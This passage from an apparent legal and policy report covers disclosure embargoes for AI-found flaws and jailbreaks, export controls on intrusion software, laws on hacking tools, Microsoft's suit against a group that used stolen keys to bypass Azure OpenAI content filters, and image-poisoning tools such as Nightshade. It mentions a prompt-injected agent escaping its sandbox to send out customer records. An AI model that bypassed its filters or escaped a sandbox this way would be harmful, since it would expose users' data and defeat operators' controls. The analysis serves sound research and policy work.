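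Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, argued for keeping embargoes. He pointed out that a small model on a home computer can find some flaws, while finding others takes a company like Anthropic and tens of thousands of dollars in computing. He was less worried about leaks through training, since the list allows embargoes of at most 14 days and developers take much longer to train a new model. He also argued that AI speeds up finding flaws more than fixing them, and that abandoning embargoes would not produce any fixes but would turn every report into an emergency and interrupt the few people who can write fixes.

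Dahlman's distinction by cost makes more sense than a single rule for everything AI finds, but it is hard to apply. A maintainer may not know what a search cost, and a search that is expensive this year may be cheap next year. AI can also help with the backlog. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Walton (2026) supported Anthropic's suggestions that maintainers use AI to check reports, remove duplicates and draft patches. He warned, however, that a project then needs very thorough tests, since people may not look closely at the results.

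Six months later, there was still no common deadline for disclosing flaws. The longest embargo on oss-security was 14 days, and Anthropic had announced 30 or 45 days for the flaws it reports. Project Zero still allowed 90 days, so Apple had until January 28, 2027, to fix flaws it learned about on October 30. Google applies the same 90-day deadline to reports from Big Sleep, its AI system for finding flaws.

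Project Zero's early announcements have also become more questionable, because an AI agent may now be able to find a flaw from a rough idea of where it lies. Willis described the announcements as "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", but the team's list shows that on August 25, 2026, it sent Apple 14 reports about the code that reads image files. The announcements still help phone makers and other companies prepare, so the team may have to choose between naming the product and protecting the embargo.

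### What changes when the flaw is a jailbreak

After patching a software flaw, a programmer can check that the exploit no longer works. A jailbreak has no exact patch, and a slightly different prompt may get past whatever the model's maker changes. This makes a deadline harder to enforce, because the maker and the researcher may disagree about whether the maker has met it. Project Zero's 30-day delay also depends on a date when the fix was complete, and a jailbreak may never have one.

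The same jailbreak prompt may work on one attempt and fail on the next, so a company that tries it once and sees a refusal may wrongly dismiss the report. A partial fix is hard to judge for the same reason. Suppose a jailbreak works in 40% of attempts and a new classifier reduces this to 2%. An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts still has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once. Whether this counts as fixed depends on how many attempts the company allows before it closes an account and how much harm one success can do.

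Two people who report the same software flaw can show that they mean the same piece of code, but often nobody can tell whether two differently worded jailbreak prompts exploit the same weakness. This makes it hard to assign a CVE number to a jailbreak or to calculate a rediscovery rate like the one Herr and colleagues published. Counting identical prompts would help little, since an attacker can use any prompt that works.

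Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models, so many makers may need to know at once. The finder must choose between telling only one company, which leaves the others exposed, and telling all of them, which makes a leak more likely. Spectre and Meltdown are the closest precedent in Project Zero's records, and they needed more than twice the usual 90 days before disclosure. AI companies' own reporting programs mostly deal with one company at a time.

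Project Zero defends publishing unfixed flaws on the grounds that an attacker must do a lot more work to turn a typical report into an attack. This defense also applies poorly to jailbreaks, because a jailbreak prompt is often ready to use. A researcher can reduce the harm by describing the weakness and withholding the prompt, much as CERT/CC published flaws without exploits.

Jailbreaks of closed models are in one respect easier to deal with than software flaws, because the maker can update the model for all users at once and doesn't have to allow 30 days for people to install a patch. Publishing a jailbreak of an open-weight model after a missed deadline may push the maker to improve the next version, but it also gives the jailbreak to everyone who keeps a copy of the old one.

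## Export controls on intrusion software since 2013

In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed export controls to carry out a 2013 international agreement, which was partly meant to keep hacking tools away from repressive governments. The proposal would have required a license for some of the messages researchers send when they report security flaws. Coordinated disclosure depends on these messages, because researchers must be able to send details of a flaw to whoever can fix it, often in another country. The US rules that took effect in 2022 are the nearest precedent for licensing tools that attack AI systems, because they control the programs that generate and deliver attacks.

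### Why Wassenaar's members acted

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement on export controls for conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists 42 members, including the United States, most of Europe, India and Russia, but not China or Israel. The members agree on lists of goods by consensus, then each writes the lists into its own law and decides its own license applications. No member can veto another's exports, as Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) point out in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, so a government can agree to control spyware and still approve every sale of it.

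In the early 2010s, a series of cases drew attention to governments that used surveillance technology to oppress people. Human rights groups pressed for export controls, and Ruohonen and Kimppa credit them with a strong influence on the 2013 decision. A government that spies on its critics is unlikely to prosecute itself for hacking, but officials in the seller's country can refuse to license the sale. US officials also had security reasons for supporting controls, since the same tools could be used for espionage or to disrupt networks.

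Rights groups, which had almost universally opposed controls on encryption in the 1990s, disagreed about controls on intrusion software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had campaigned against the encryption controls, sided with the security industry, while other groups wanted governments to restrict hacking tools.

### What the 2013 text controls

The members added one entry for equipment that monitors internet traffic across a whole country or large region, and others related to "intrusion software". A program is intrusion software if it meets both of these conditions:

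1. Someone specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by "monitoring tools", such as antivirus products and firewalls, or to defeat "protective countermeasures". These are techniques for the safe execution of code, such as sandboxing, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer.
2. It extracts data from a device, changes data on it, or alters the normal path of a running program so that it carries out instructions from outside.

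The definition leaves out debuggers, tools for reverse engineering and software that protects copyrighted files.

The members controlled the systems and software that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology (meaning technical information) for developing it. Intrusion software itself needs no license under these entries. With commercial spyware, for example, the program hidden on a victim's phone would be intrusion software, while the console an official uses to send it and collect the victim's messages would be a controlled product.

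This choice lets antivirus researchers share malware samples without a license and puts the burden on companies that sell complete hacking systems. Akin Gump's *New Controls on Cybersecurity Items* shows that the US encryption rules have a similar structure, controlling products that use cryptography rather than encryption itself. But researchers also exchange information about how to develop intrusion software, which they need to understand and defend against attacks.

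### The American proposal of May 2015

The European Union copied the definition into its regulations word for word. The United States took much longer. BIS, the Commerce Department's licensing agency, first requested public comment on a draft, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015).

Under the draft, exporters would have needed a license for every country except Canada, with almost no exceptions. BIS would have looked favorably on exports to most American subsidiaries abroad, to business partners in friendly countries and to the governments of four close allies. It would have judged other applications case by case, partly on human rights grounds. It would normally have refused a license for anything that included or supported a zero-day exploit or a rootkit (software that hides an intruder's presence). Applicants might also have had to submit source code.

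BIS said the controls would cover penetration-testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks in search of weaknesses. The controls would also cover "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers and network-capable devices". BIS expected to issue broad licenses but acknowledged that it did not know what effect the rule would have.

BIS's draft rule received almost 300 comments. According to BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021), many commenters argued that the text covered more than its drafters intended, burdened legitimate business and could cripple security research. A Google spokesperson called the draft dangerously broad and vague.

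Sergey Bratus, a security researcher at Dartmouth College, raised one of the most specific objections, using the example of a project on devices for "smart" electricity grids (Bratus, 2015). The manufacturers would not have given his team access to the devices without a nondisclosure agreement, so the exemption for published research would not have helped. Many of his graduate students were foreign, and telling them about a flaw could have counted as a deemed export even inside the United States. If the flaw was new, the information might also have fallen under the policy of refusing licenses for zero-day capabilities. The draft never took effect, so it did not block this work, but Bratus's example shows how it could have stopped people from discussing a flaw they were trying to fix.

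BIS had tried to reassure researchers that they could still exchange samples of exploits and information about the causes of a flaw. Bratus replied that samples were not enough, because researchers also explain why an attack works and how to produce others like it, so that they can defend against the whole class. He compared this to algebra, where someone who understands the quadratic formula can solve any quadratic equation. On his reading, a good explanation of an unknown flaw was a "zero-day exploit capability".

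Bratus also listed defensive products that the draft appeared to cover. Antivirus companies run captured malware in sandboxes built to communicate with it. Cisco had released a tool that broke into the ransomware program TeslaCrypt to recover victims' files. Other tools generate exploits automatically to show software makers which flaws are dangerous. Bratus argued that restricting automation would favor attackers, because defenders have to protect whole organizations or the whole internet. That argument applies well to adversarial optimization tools, because defenders need to generate far more attacks than a criminal does.

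### What changed in 2017

The United States did not amend its draft. It went back to the other Wassenaar members in 2016 and 2017 and, according to Ruohonen and Kimppa, tried to get rid of the concept of intrusion software altogether. That failed, but in December 2017 the members published three changes:

- The entries for hardware and software now refer to "command and control" of intrusion software, to aim more precisely at tools that people can use maliciously.
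- The controls on technology no longer apply to information that people exchange for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.
- Products that only provide basic software updates are exempt.

Vulnerability disclosure means identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it, or analyzing it with them, in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about a security incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) list software developers, network administrators and organizers of bug bounties among such people.

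Because of these exclusions, researchers who report a flaw do not have to rely on the exemption for published information. BIS confirms that a researcher may now send a foreign company the exploit and an explanation of it without a license, even if neither will become public.

The exclusions do not cover everything researchers share. If a researcher privately teaches a colleague abroad to develop an exploit, and the colleague is not responsible for fixing anything, the information may still be controlled technology. Commenters asked BIS to exempt this kind of routine sharing. BIS refused, saying that much of what worried them, such as descriptions of attackers' tactics or of which products had flaws, was already outside the controls.

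### License Exception ACE

BIS published new rules in October 2021. They took effect on March 7, 2022, and BIS revised them that May. In principle, exporters still need a license for most destinations, but a new license exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), removes the requirement for most of those destinations.

Whether ACE applies depends on who receives the product and where. Country Group E consists of countries that the US government embargoes or accuses of supporting terrorism. Group D consists of countries that raise national security or weapons concerns. Its subgroups D:1 and D:5, which both include China, have the tightest rules. The table shows when an exporter of a controlled hacking product needs a license.

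| Recipient | For most purposes | For vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone in Group E | License | License |
| Government body of a Group D country | License | License |
| Most private recipients in D:1 or D:5 | License | No license |
| Bank, insurer, hospital or US subsidiary in D:1 or D:5 | No license | No license |
| Private recipient elsewhere | No license | No license |
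| Government body outside Groups D and E | No license | No license |

Narrow exceptions cover some government bodies in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan. The controls are also looser for information about developing intrusion software than for the products, because the 2017 exclusion for disclosure applies even when the recipient is a government.

Exporters cannot use the ACE license exception if they know, or have reason to know, that the recipient will use the product on a computer system without its owner's permission. The rule therefore distinguishes red teams from criminals by whether they have that permission, and it makes the seller responsible for asking about the buyer.

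The rules treat anyone acting on behalf of a government as part of that government. One company objected that it would have to check the affiliations of foreign researchers before discussing flaws with them. According to the Federal Register (2022), BIS agreed that exporters would sometimes have to do this but kept the requirement, because Group D governments could otherwise obtain the tools through contractors.

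The 2021 rules drew only 12 comments, compared with almost 300 in 2015. BIS put the yearly cost of compliance at $2,520. One commenter called this a gross underestimate, but none offered another figure. The smaller response suggests that the exclusions met many of the researchers' objections. It may also reflect how little the rules cover, since many commercial penetration-testing products contain encryption and so stay under the encryption rules. In 2022, BIS closed a loophole in the encryption rules that would have let a seller avoid ACE's ban on unauthorized use by adding encryption to a hacking tool.

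### Whether abusive governments buy less

There is no public count of spyware sales to abusive governments before and after 2013, so nobody can say whether the controls reduced them. Wassenaar's members exchange information about licensing and enforcement, but the chair's yearly statement includes no figures for refused licenses. Ruohonen and Kimppa noted in 2019 that very little was known about the industry that sells offensive tools.

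According to BIS, American exporters made 980 shipments in 2020, worth about $39 million, in existing product categories that the new rules affected. BIS expected 120 of them to need a license because they went to countries in Country Groups D:1 or D:5. The product categories include much besides hacking tools, and the figures do not show who the buyers were or how they used the products.

The controls may have had a modest effect at best, because a seller can operate from a country outside the arrangement, and a member government that values the buyer's friendship can approve the sale. Still, spyware is a better target for export controls than encryption was in the 1990s. Few companies sell it, it is expensive, and customers often need continuing support, so refusing a license could deprive a government of that support as well as the program. This is an argument for trying the controls,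 but it isn't evidence that they worked.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The intrusion-software entries appear not to have changed recently. The list updates that the Wassenaar Arrangement's chair announced in December 2025 covered items such as lasers, cameras and parachutes. The EU updated its own list to match in September 2026, and *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported additions for chipmaking, advanced computing and additive manufacturing. Wassenaar's next annual meeting was due in December 2026.

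According to the Harvard Law Review, the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's AI models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 by naming them in a letter. It could in principle have classified them under an entry on its control list instead, the Review explains.

### Reading the definition against a jailbreak tool

No court or agency is known to have decided whether a tool such as garak or PyRIT falls under these entries, so what follows is only an interpretation of their text.

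The search program that someone runs against the bank's chatbot would be a controlled product only if the prompts it generates were intrusion software. A prompt is ordinary text, so it is doubtful that it counts as software. A safety classifier might count as a monitoring tool, since it checks what goes into and comes out of the model. But a chatbot's training to refuse harmful requests does not look much like a protective countermeasure, because it is not a technique for the safe execution of code.

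The second condition fits even less well. The prompt does not extract data as spyware does when it copies messages, because the chatbot writes the scam script itself. The prompt also does not change the normal path of a program to run outside instructions. A chatbot normally follows users' instructions, and the model performs the same kind of computation whether it refuses or complies.

The definition fits better when the target is an AI agent that can read files and run commands. If a prompt tricks the agent into escaping its sandbox and sending out a customer's records, the attack defeats a countermeasure named in the text and extracts data. A program specially designed to generate such attacks might then be controlled, if a prompt counts as software.

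Even then, the exemption for published material would cover a publicly available tool. The closest official comparison is BIS's guidance on jailbreaking phones, which means removing the manufacturer's restrictions. BIS advises that a commercially sold tool specially designed to deliver jailbreaking exploits could need an export license, but that the rules would not apply if the software was publicly available. Anyone can download garak and PyRIT, so they would be outside the rules whether or not they met the definition.

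A company that sold an unpublished search program to a foreign government might need a license. It probably would not need one if it kept the program on its own servers in the United States and only ran tests for clients abroad, because BIS does not treat running penetration-testing software from a US server as an export. A researcher could send an unpublished tool to a private AI company in China without a license to help it fix a flaw, but would need one to send the tool to a Chinese government laboratory.

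BIS does not control a program that is itself intrusion software, even if it also generates or delivers other intrusion software. An AI agent that broke into systems and wrote new attacks might therefore be exempt from a control that applied to a simpler tool.

A government that wanted to license jailbreak tools would need a new definition and would have to decide whether to keep the exemption for published code. If it kept the exemption, the license would cover only tools that people sell or share privately, where a seller can at least find out who the buyer is. If the United States dropped the exemption to cover garak and PyRIT, it would face the constitutional objections that Bernstein and Junger raised.

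## Laws against making and sharing hacking tools

Export controls apply when a tool crosses a border, but many countries also criminalize making or sharing hacking tools domestically. Since a criminal and a security tester may need the same tool, whether a crime has been committed depends mostly on what the maker or supplier intended. European prosecutors have had such laws for almost two decades. In two recent American cases, companies instead sued under copyright, trade-secret and other laws.

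### The Budapest Convention

The Council of Europe opened the Convention on Cybercrime, usually called the Budapest Convention, for signature in November 2001. Article 6 requires member countries to punish people who produce, sell, import or distribute certain tools for breaking into computers, intercepting or damaging data, or seriously disrupting a system. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) explains that criminals' demand for such tools could create a black market, and that the drafters wanted to stop the trade "at the source".

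The drafters debated dual-use tools at length. They rejected covering only tools designed exclusively for crime because they expected that prosecutors could hardly ever prove exclusive design. They also rejected covering every tool and relying only on the person's intent. As a compromise, Article 6 covers tools designed or adapted "primarily" to commit one of the listed offenses, which the drafters thought would usually exclude dual-use tools.

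A prosecutor must also prove that the accused acted without right and directly intended that someone use the tool for one of those offenses. A separate paragraph excludes tools for authorized testing or for protecting a computer. Countries can opt out of most of Article 6, but they must at least punish the sale or distribution of passwords and other access codes.

### Section 3A in the United Kingdom

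British law puts less weight on the tool. Parliament added section 3A to the Computer Misuse Act through an act it passed in 2006. Under the official text, *Computer misuse offences*, a person commits an offense in any of these ways:

1. Making, adapting or supplying an article, or offering to supply it, with the intention that someone use it for a computer offense.
2. Supplying an article, or offering to, in the belief that someone is likely to use it for a computer offense.
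3. Obtaining an article in order to use it for a computer offense or to supply it for such use.

An "article" can be a program or just data, so a file of jailbreak prompts could count. Prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone designed it for crime. Section 3A has no separate exception for authorized testing, so testers rely on lacking the intent or belief that the offence requires.

The second offense caused the most concern, because anyone who publishes a good security tool knows that some criminals may use it. Virus Bulletin's *Guidelines issued for UK hacker tool ban* (2008) reported that many people in the security industry feared the law would threaten useful research tools. After they lobbied the government, prosecutors received guidelines on how to apply the section.

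The Crown Prosecution Service's current guidance, *Computer Misuse Act*, says that suspicion differs from belief and that possession alone is not an offense. To judge whether criminal use was likely, prosecutors consider whether the tool's sole purpose was crime, whether it is sold through legitimate channels, and whether many people use it legitimately. They also consider whether the supplier gave it to a vetted group of professionals or posted it openly.

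These factors favor established products. Garak and PyRIT have large companies behind them and many legitimate users, though anyone can download them. A graduate student's new jailbreaking program has no users yet, is not for sale and may be open to everyone, so it does worse on most of the factors even if the student means well. According to the Computer Crime Research Center, Richard Clayton, a computer scientist at Cambridge, similarly objected in 2008 that asking whether a tool is for sale ignores the large amount of free software.

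The examples in the prosecutors' guidance are far from academic research. One young man received two years in prison after attacking the websites of Oxford and Cambridge universities and Kent Police. He pleaded guilty to offenses including section 3A. A teenager was sentenced to 21 months after writing and selling a program for overwhelming websites with traffic, which led to 1.7 million attacks. Both cases suggest that prosecutors pursue people who attack systems or profit from attacks, but they are sentencing examples and don't show how many researchers kept their tools private.

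Guidance can also change without a vote in Parliament. The CyberUp Campaign's *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’* (2020) argued that only a change in the law would reassure researchers. The government has since planned a statutory defense, but disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported in July that it would cover only about 300 of the country's 69,600 cybersecurity professionals. To qualify, researchers would need British nationality and chartered accreditation, and they would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, without confirming it. They also could not use automated tools, so the defense would do little for anyone who runs an automated search for jailbreaks.

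### Germany's section 202c

Germany's version, section 202c of the criminal code, took effect in August 2007. It punishes people who prepare certain computer offenses by making, obtaining or distributing programs "whose purpose" is to commit them. The upper house of parliament worried that this wording was too broad. The government replied that the law did not cover dual-use tools, but it did not change the wording.

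Three people challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court. One ran a company that broke into clients' networks with their permission, sometimes using malware from anonymous hacker forums. Another was a computer science professor in Berlin who gave students security tools, including the network scanner nmap, and knew that a few students had misused them. The third used nmap on a Linux computer. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the court that a program's purpose depends on how someone uses it, and that criminals could still get their tools from abroad.

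In *BVerfG 2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the Bundesverfassungsgericht dismissed the complaints as inadmissible because the law did not apply to what the three complainants described. The court distinguished a program's purpose from what it can do. Section 202c covers a program only if someone developed or modified it with the intention of committing one of the listed offenses, and if this intention is outwardly visible, for example in the program's design or in advertising clearly aimed at illegal use. Without such an intention, even a program that is especially suitable for crime falls outside the section.

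Some of the security company's malware probably met this test, but the court found that the company could still obtain it, because testing a system with the owner's permission is not preparation for a crime. This holds even if others who download from the same forum have criminal plans.

The decision eased much of the researchers' fear. The court added that punishing people for tools that are merely suitable for crime would violate the constitutional rule that criminal offenses must be defined by law. This makes it hard for a later prosecutor to interpret the offense more broadly. But people who share actual malware with strangers have less protection. Most German scholars thought it was enough for the accused to expect a crime and accept that it might happen, which is a lower standard than the direct intent in the Budapest Convention.

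| | Budapest Convention, Article 6 | UK, section 3A | Germany, section 202c |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool | Designed or adapted primarily for an offense | Any program or data | A program whose purpose is an offense |
| The person's state of mind | Direct intent that someone use it for an offense | Intent or, for suppliers, belief that such use is likely | Preparing an offense; accepting that one may follow is probably enough |
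| Authorized testing | Express exception | No separate exception | Not an offense, according to the court |
| Longest prison sentence | Each country decides | Two years | One year, as of 2009 |

Garak's developers compare it to nmap, so the German decision is encouraging for them. But anyone can copy and adapt garak, and a copy that someone rebuilds and advertises for fraud could fall under section 202c even though the original does not. The German test suits open-source software fairly well because liability for each version depends on what its own developer intended.

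### Whether a jailbreak is a computer offense

All three laws apply only to tools for committing certain other offenses. If jailbreaking a chatbot is not one of those offenses, supplying a tool for it is not a crime under these laws.

The British offense most likely to apply is unauthorized access, though two older cases support different conclusions. In one, an employee with access to some client accounts looked at others and passed the details to people who forged credit cards. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that this was unauthorized access, but said that an employee is guilty only if the employer clearly defined the limits of access. An AI company could argue that its terms of use define such limits.

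In the other case, two police officers had a computer operator look up records for their private use. They were not guilty of unauthorized access, because the operator was allowed to search for records when officers asked. A customer who persuades a bank's chatbot to write a scam script is in a somewhat similar position, although the chatbot is part of the computer system and not a person with authority to use it. If the customer is allowed to send the chatbot messages and takes no one's data, it seems doubtful that a clever message alone is unauthorized access. The argument for an offense is much stronger if the message makes an AI agent hand over other customers' records.

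British fraud law may fit the scam better. Making or supplying articles for use in fraud carries up to ten years in prison, and possessing them up to five. The Crown Prosecution Service suggests these charges for phishing emails and cloned websites. If a court treated a file of jailbreak prompts the same way, the prosecutor would have to connect the file to a fraud but would not have to show that the jailbreak was unauthorized access. The bank's engineer could hold the same file without committing the offense.

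### AI tools for producing child sexual abuse material

The British government proposed a stricter law for AI tools designed to produce sexual abuse images of children. Its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, would make it an offense to possess, make or supply such tools, with a maximum sentence of five years. Unlike section 3A, this offense covers possession. These tools cause severe harm and have almost no legitimate use, so a ban would hinder defenders very little.

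It could still obstruct testing, because a developer may have to try generating child abuse images to find out whether an ordinary image generator can produce them, and any resulting image is illegal whatever the tester intended. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment that would let it authorize AI developers and child-protection organizations to run these tests. The German court could protect testers on the basis of their lawful purpose, but that does not work when the output itself is illegal. Under the amendment, officials would instead decide in advance who could test. This is easier to justify for abuse images than for jailbreaks in general, where many useful findings come from outsiders.

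### Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139

In the United States, Microsoft filed a civil suit against a group it calls Storm-2139. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists the case as filed in a federal court in Virginia on December 19, 2024. The court unsealed the case in January 2025, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*.

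Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the group stole keys that identified paying customers of the Azure OpenAI Service, Microsoft's cloud version of OpenAI's models. The group built software that let less skilled people use the stolen keys and get around the service's content filters. It sold access with detailed instructions, and customers made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and made these claims:

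- Computer misuse: the defendants entered Microsoft's computers without authorization.
- Copyright: they bypassed technical measures that control access to Microsoft's software, and several of them supplied tools primarily designed for this.
- Trademark: images carried hidden data that identified Microsoft as their source.
- Racketeering: the group operated through repeated fraud.
- Virginia state law: they trespassed on Microsoft's computers and interfered with its contracts.

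The copyright claims matter most for makers of jailbreak tools. They rest on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, or supplying tools made primarily to do so. Microsoft argues that its service software, including its filters, is a copyrighted work. Under each of the two copyright claims, it asks for $200 to $2,500 per violation as an alternative to its actual losses. It alleges at least 2,500 violations, and for 2,500 the total would be between $500,000 and $6.25 million per claim.

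Using a stolen key to enter a closed service is fairly close to what section 1201 describes. Microsoft also argues that bypassing the content filter gave access to parts of its software that would otherwise have been closed. If courts accepted this argument, supplying a jailbreak tool could violate copyright law even if every user had a paid account. But the filter mainly controls what the model produces, and it is less clear that the filter controls access to the underlying software.

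Courts do not accept every digital barrier as an access control. In December 2025 a court rejected the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had violated section 1201 by ignoring robots.txt, a file that website owners use to ask automated programs to stay away from parts of a site. According to Sookman (2025), the court considered such a file a mere request because a program can reach the pages simply by ignoring it. A content filter is more than a request because it can block a prompt, but a model's trained tendency to refuse is harder to classify.

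Microsoft won early court orders that let it seize a website the group depended on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that members then began to blame one another, and some apparently wrote to the company's lawyers to accuse others. The company had also identified two people in the United States, whom it did not name because of possible criminal investigations. It left the images and prompts out of its filings so they would not spread further.

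Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases through June 2026, reports the seizure but no judgment. The case is therefore good evidence that a company can quickly disrupt a business that sells stolen access, but it has not settled whether a jailbreak violates copyright law. Much of the disruption also came from Microsoft's own technical response. Microsoft canceled and replaced the stolen keys about three months before it sued, and according to the complaint, the group would otherwise have kept using them beyond September 2024.

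### The refused exemption for AI research

Section 1201 can also worry researchers with no criminal purpose. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt some uses from the ban on bypassing access controls. Researchers asked for an exemption to study generative AI for bias and other harmful behavior, but the Librarian refused in October 2024 on the US Copyright Office's recommendation.

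The Copyright Office found that the researchers' problems came mainly from AI companies' control over their own platforms, such as the power to close an account, rather than from section 1201, so an exemption would not have solved them. It did not dismiss the research as unimportant. Its reasoning is sound for account bans, which a company can impose under its terms of use whatever copyright law says, but less reassuring about lawsuits. Four months later, Microsoft's amended complaint treated getting around a content filter as a violation of section 1201. A researcher with a lawful account differs greatly from a seller of stolen keys, but Microsoft's argument about filters does not depend on the stolen keys, so it could apply to both.

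These exemptions also cover only the act of bypassing a control. The Librarian has no power to exempt people who supply tools for it, so even a successful request would not have protected someone who published a jailbreaking program. Researchers could ask again in the next round, for which petitions were due on August 24, 2026.

### The order to delete iPhone research

In July 2026 a federal judge in Georgia ordered the security company Paradigm Shift Technology to delete research it had already published. According to *Policy Pulse*, the company had posted an article and code on June 18 about a flaw that Apple cannot patch in the permanent startup software of some iPhone chips. Magnet Forensics, which sells tools for extracting data from phones, sued on July 7, alleging that the attack came from its confidential technology, which a former Magnet contractor had seen. Paradigm Shift replied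 that its research was independent.

After a hearing, the judge found that Magnet was likely to win on its trade-secret and contract claims, and gave the company and the contractor until the end of July 23 to remove the material. This early ruling did not decide the case. By then the research had been public for five weeks, so the order could remove the original pages but not copies readers had saved.

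The order shows a gap in researchers' legal protection. Companies' safe-harbor promises mostly protect researchers from claims under anti-hacking laws, and *Policy Pulse* points out that they do nothing against trade-secret or contract claims. The claim here also came from a company that profits from the attack, not from the phone's maker. Trade-secret law protected the secrecy of an attack, whether or not that secrecy made phone owners safer.

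The same could happen with jailbreaks. A company that keeps a private collection of them for testing clients' models could sue a former employee who published one. US trade-secret law allows independent discovery, so an outsider who found the same jailbreak alone should win, but might first have to prove in court how they found it. Dated notes and saved results from the search would help. A researcher who once worked for the company would find this harder to prove, even if the jailbreak really was a new discovery.

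## Image-altering tools that protect faces and artwork

Researchers in adversarial machine learning usually call the person trying to make a model fail the attacker, and the person running the model the defender. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) uses these terms for people who alter their photos to escape face recognition, but points out that the "defender" in this case is the one trying to invade someone's privacy. Artists who alter their pictures to stop image generators from copying their work are in a similar position. People have downloaded programs for these purposes millions of times, so a rule against tools that fool AI models would affect many users who mean no harm. Researchers have shown several times that the protection can fail, which led to a public dispute over what the researchers owed the artists who relied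 on it.

### Fawkes, Glaze and Nightshade

A group at the University of Chicago that includes the computer scientists Ben Zhao and Shawn Shan made three of the best-known programs. Fawkes, released in July 2020, makes tiny changes to people's photos before they post them. If a company later trains a face-recognition model on these photos, the model learns a misleading version of the person's face and should then fail to recognize the person in an ordinary picture, such as one from a security camera. *Fawkes* (2020) reports complete protection against leading services of the time from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. By April 2021, people had downloaded the program 500,000 times.

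Fawkes poisons a model's training data rather than evading a trained model. People also use evasion to protect themselves. *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning* (2021) describes glasses that can fool face recognition, and a group that protests police use of the technology by wearing makeup designed to fool it.

The developers of Fawkes published its code with a notice that it was "intended only for personal privacy protection or academic research", according to the OECD's AI tool catalogue entry, *Fawkes*. They acknowledged that criminals could use the program to hide from agencies that rely on outside systems such as Clearview AI's, but expected it to work less well against agencies with legal access to photos. The University of Chicago's *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software* went further, stating that Fawkes has "no effect" on models built from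 legitimately obtained images, such as those the police use. The developers' account is more accurate, because some police forces use systems that companies trained on photos taken from the web without permission.

Glaze followed in March 2023. Someone at home can further train a free image generator on a few pictures by one artist, then produce new pictures in that artist's style. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) proposed that artists slightly alter their work before posting it, so that the generator learns the wrong style. In the Glaze Project's example, a realistic charcoal portrait looks unchanged to people, but a model might treat it as an abstract painting like Jackson Pollock's. The program is free, but the developers kept its code closed "so as to raise the bar for adaptive attacks", which are attacks designed to beat a specific defense. They also run a free web version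 for artists without powerful computers, open by invitation to human artists who do not use generative AI.

Nightshade, released in January 2024, is closer to an attack because it turns pictures into training data that teaches a model false associations. According to Scientific American, a few hundred such pictures are enough to make a model treat a cat as a dog. MediaNama (2024) quotes the developers as saying that companies had ignored requests to opt out of training. The developers wanted to "increase the cost of training on unlicensed data" rather than to break models.

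Artnet News reported that Nightshade had 250,000 downloads in its first five days. Glaze and Nightshade together had more than 8.8 million by June 2025, according to TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* (2025). Probably far fewer artists use them, since one person may download several versions.

### Why the protection cannot be renewed

Someone who posts an altered photo cannot update the copies that other people have saved. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, and found that newer face-recognition models already recognized people despite the alterations. One model that defeated Fawkes came out eight months after the program did. A company with a collection of altered photos could therefore wait for a better model without needing to know how Fawkes worked.

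Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded that there would be no arms race in which each side keeps responding to the other. A new version of Fawkes protects only new photos, and a company can ignore those and use old ones, because a model that learned someone's face at age 20 can still recognize it at 30. Evasion instead favors the person avoiding recognition, who can try a different pair of glasses if the first stops fooling a camera.

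The researchers published their code and argued that users' only hope was legislation to restrict face recognition. They also warned that Fawkes could reduce privacy by leading some people to post photos they would otherwise have kept offline. Fawkes's developers had already admitted that a later workaround could expose old photos, but such warnings do not always reach users. BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* recommended the program and demonstrated it on Windows 11, which Microsoft released several months after the 2021 findings.

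### The tests of Glaze

In late 2023 another group of researchers reported that their method, IMPRESS, could remove Glaze's protection. They shared their paper and code with Glaze's developers, who tested the method. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the developers reported that it had only a limited effect unless the artist was a well-known historical figure whose work the generator had already learned. They also reported problems in how the IMPRESS researchers had evaluated their method.

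In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) addressed these objections by testing Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They imitated five historical and five contemporary artists, using only protected pictures. Online raters then compared each result with an imitation based on unprotected pictures. The protection had no effect if raters chose the imitation from protected pictures half the time, and it worked if they almost never did.

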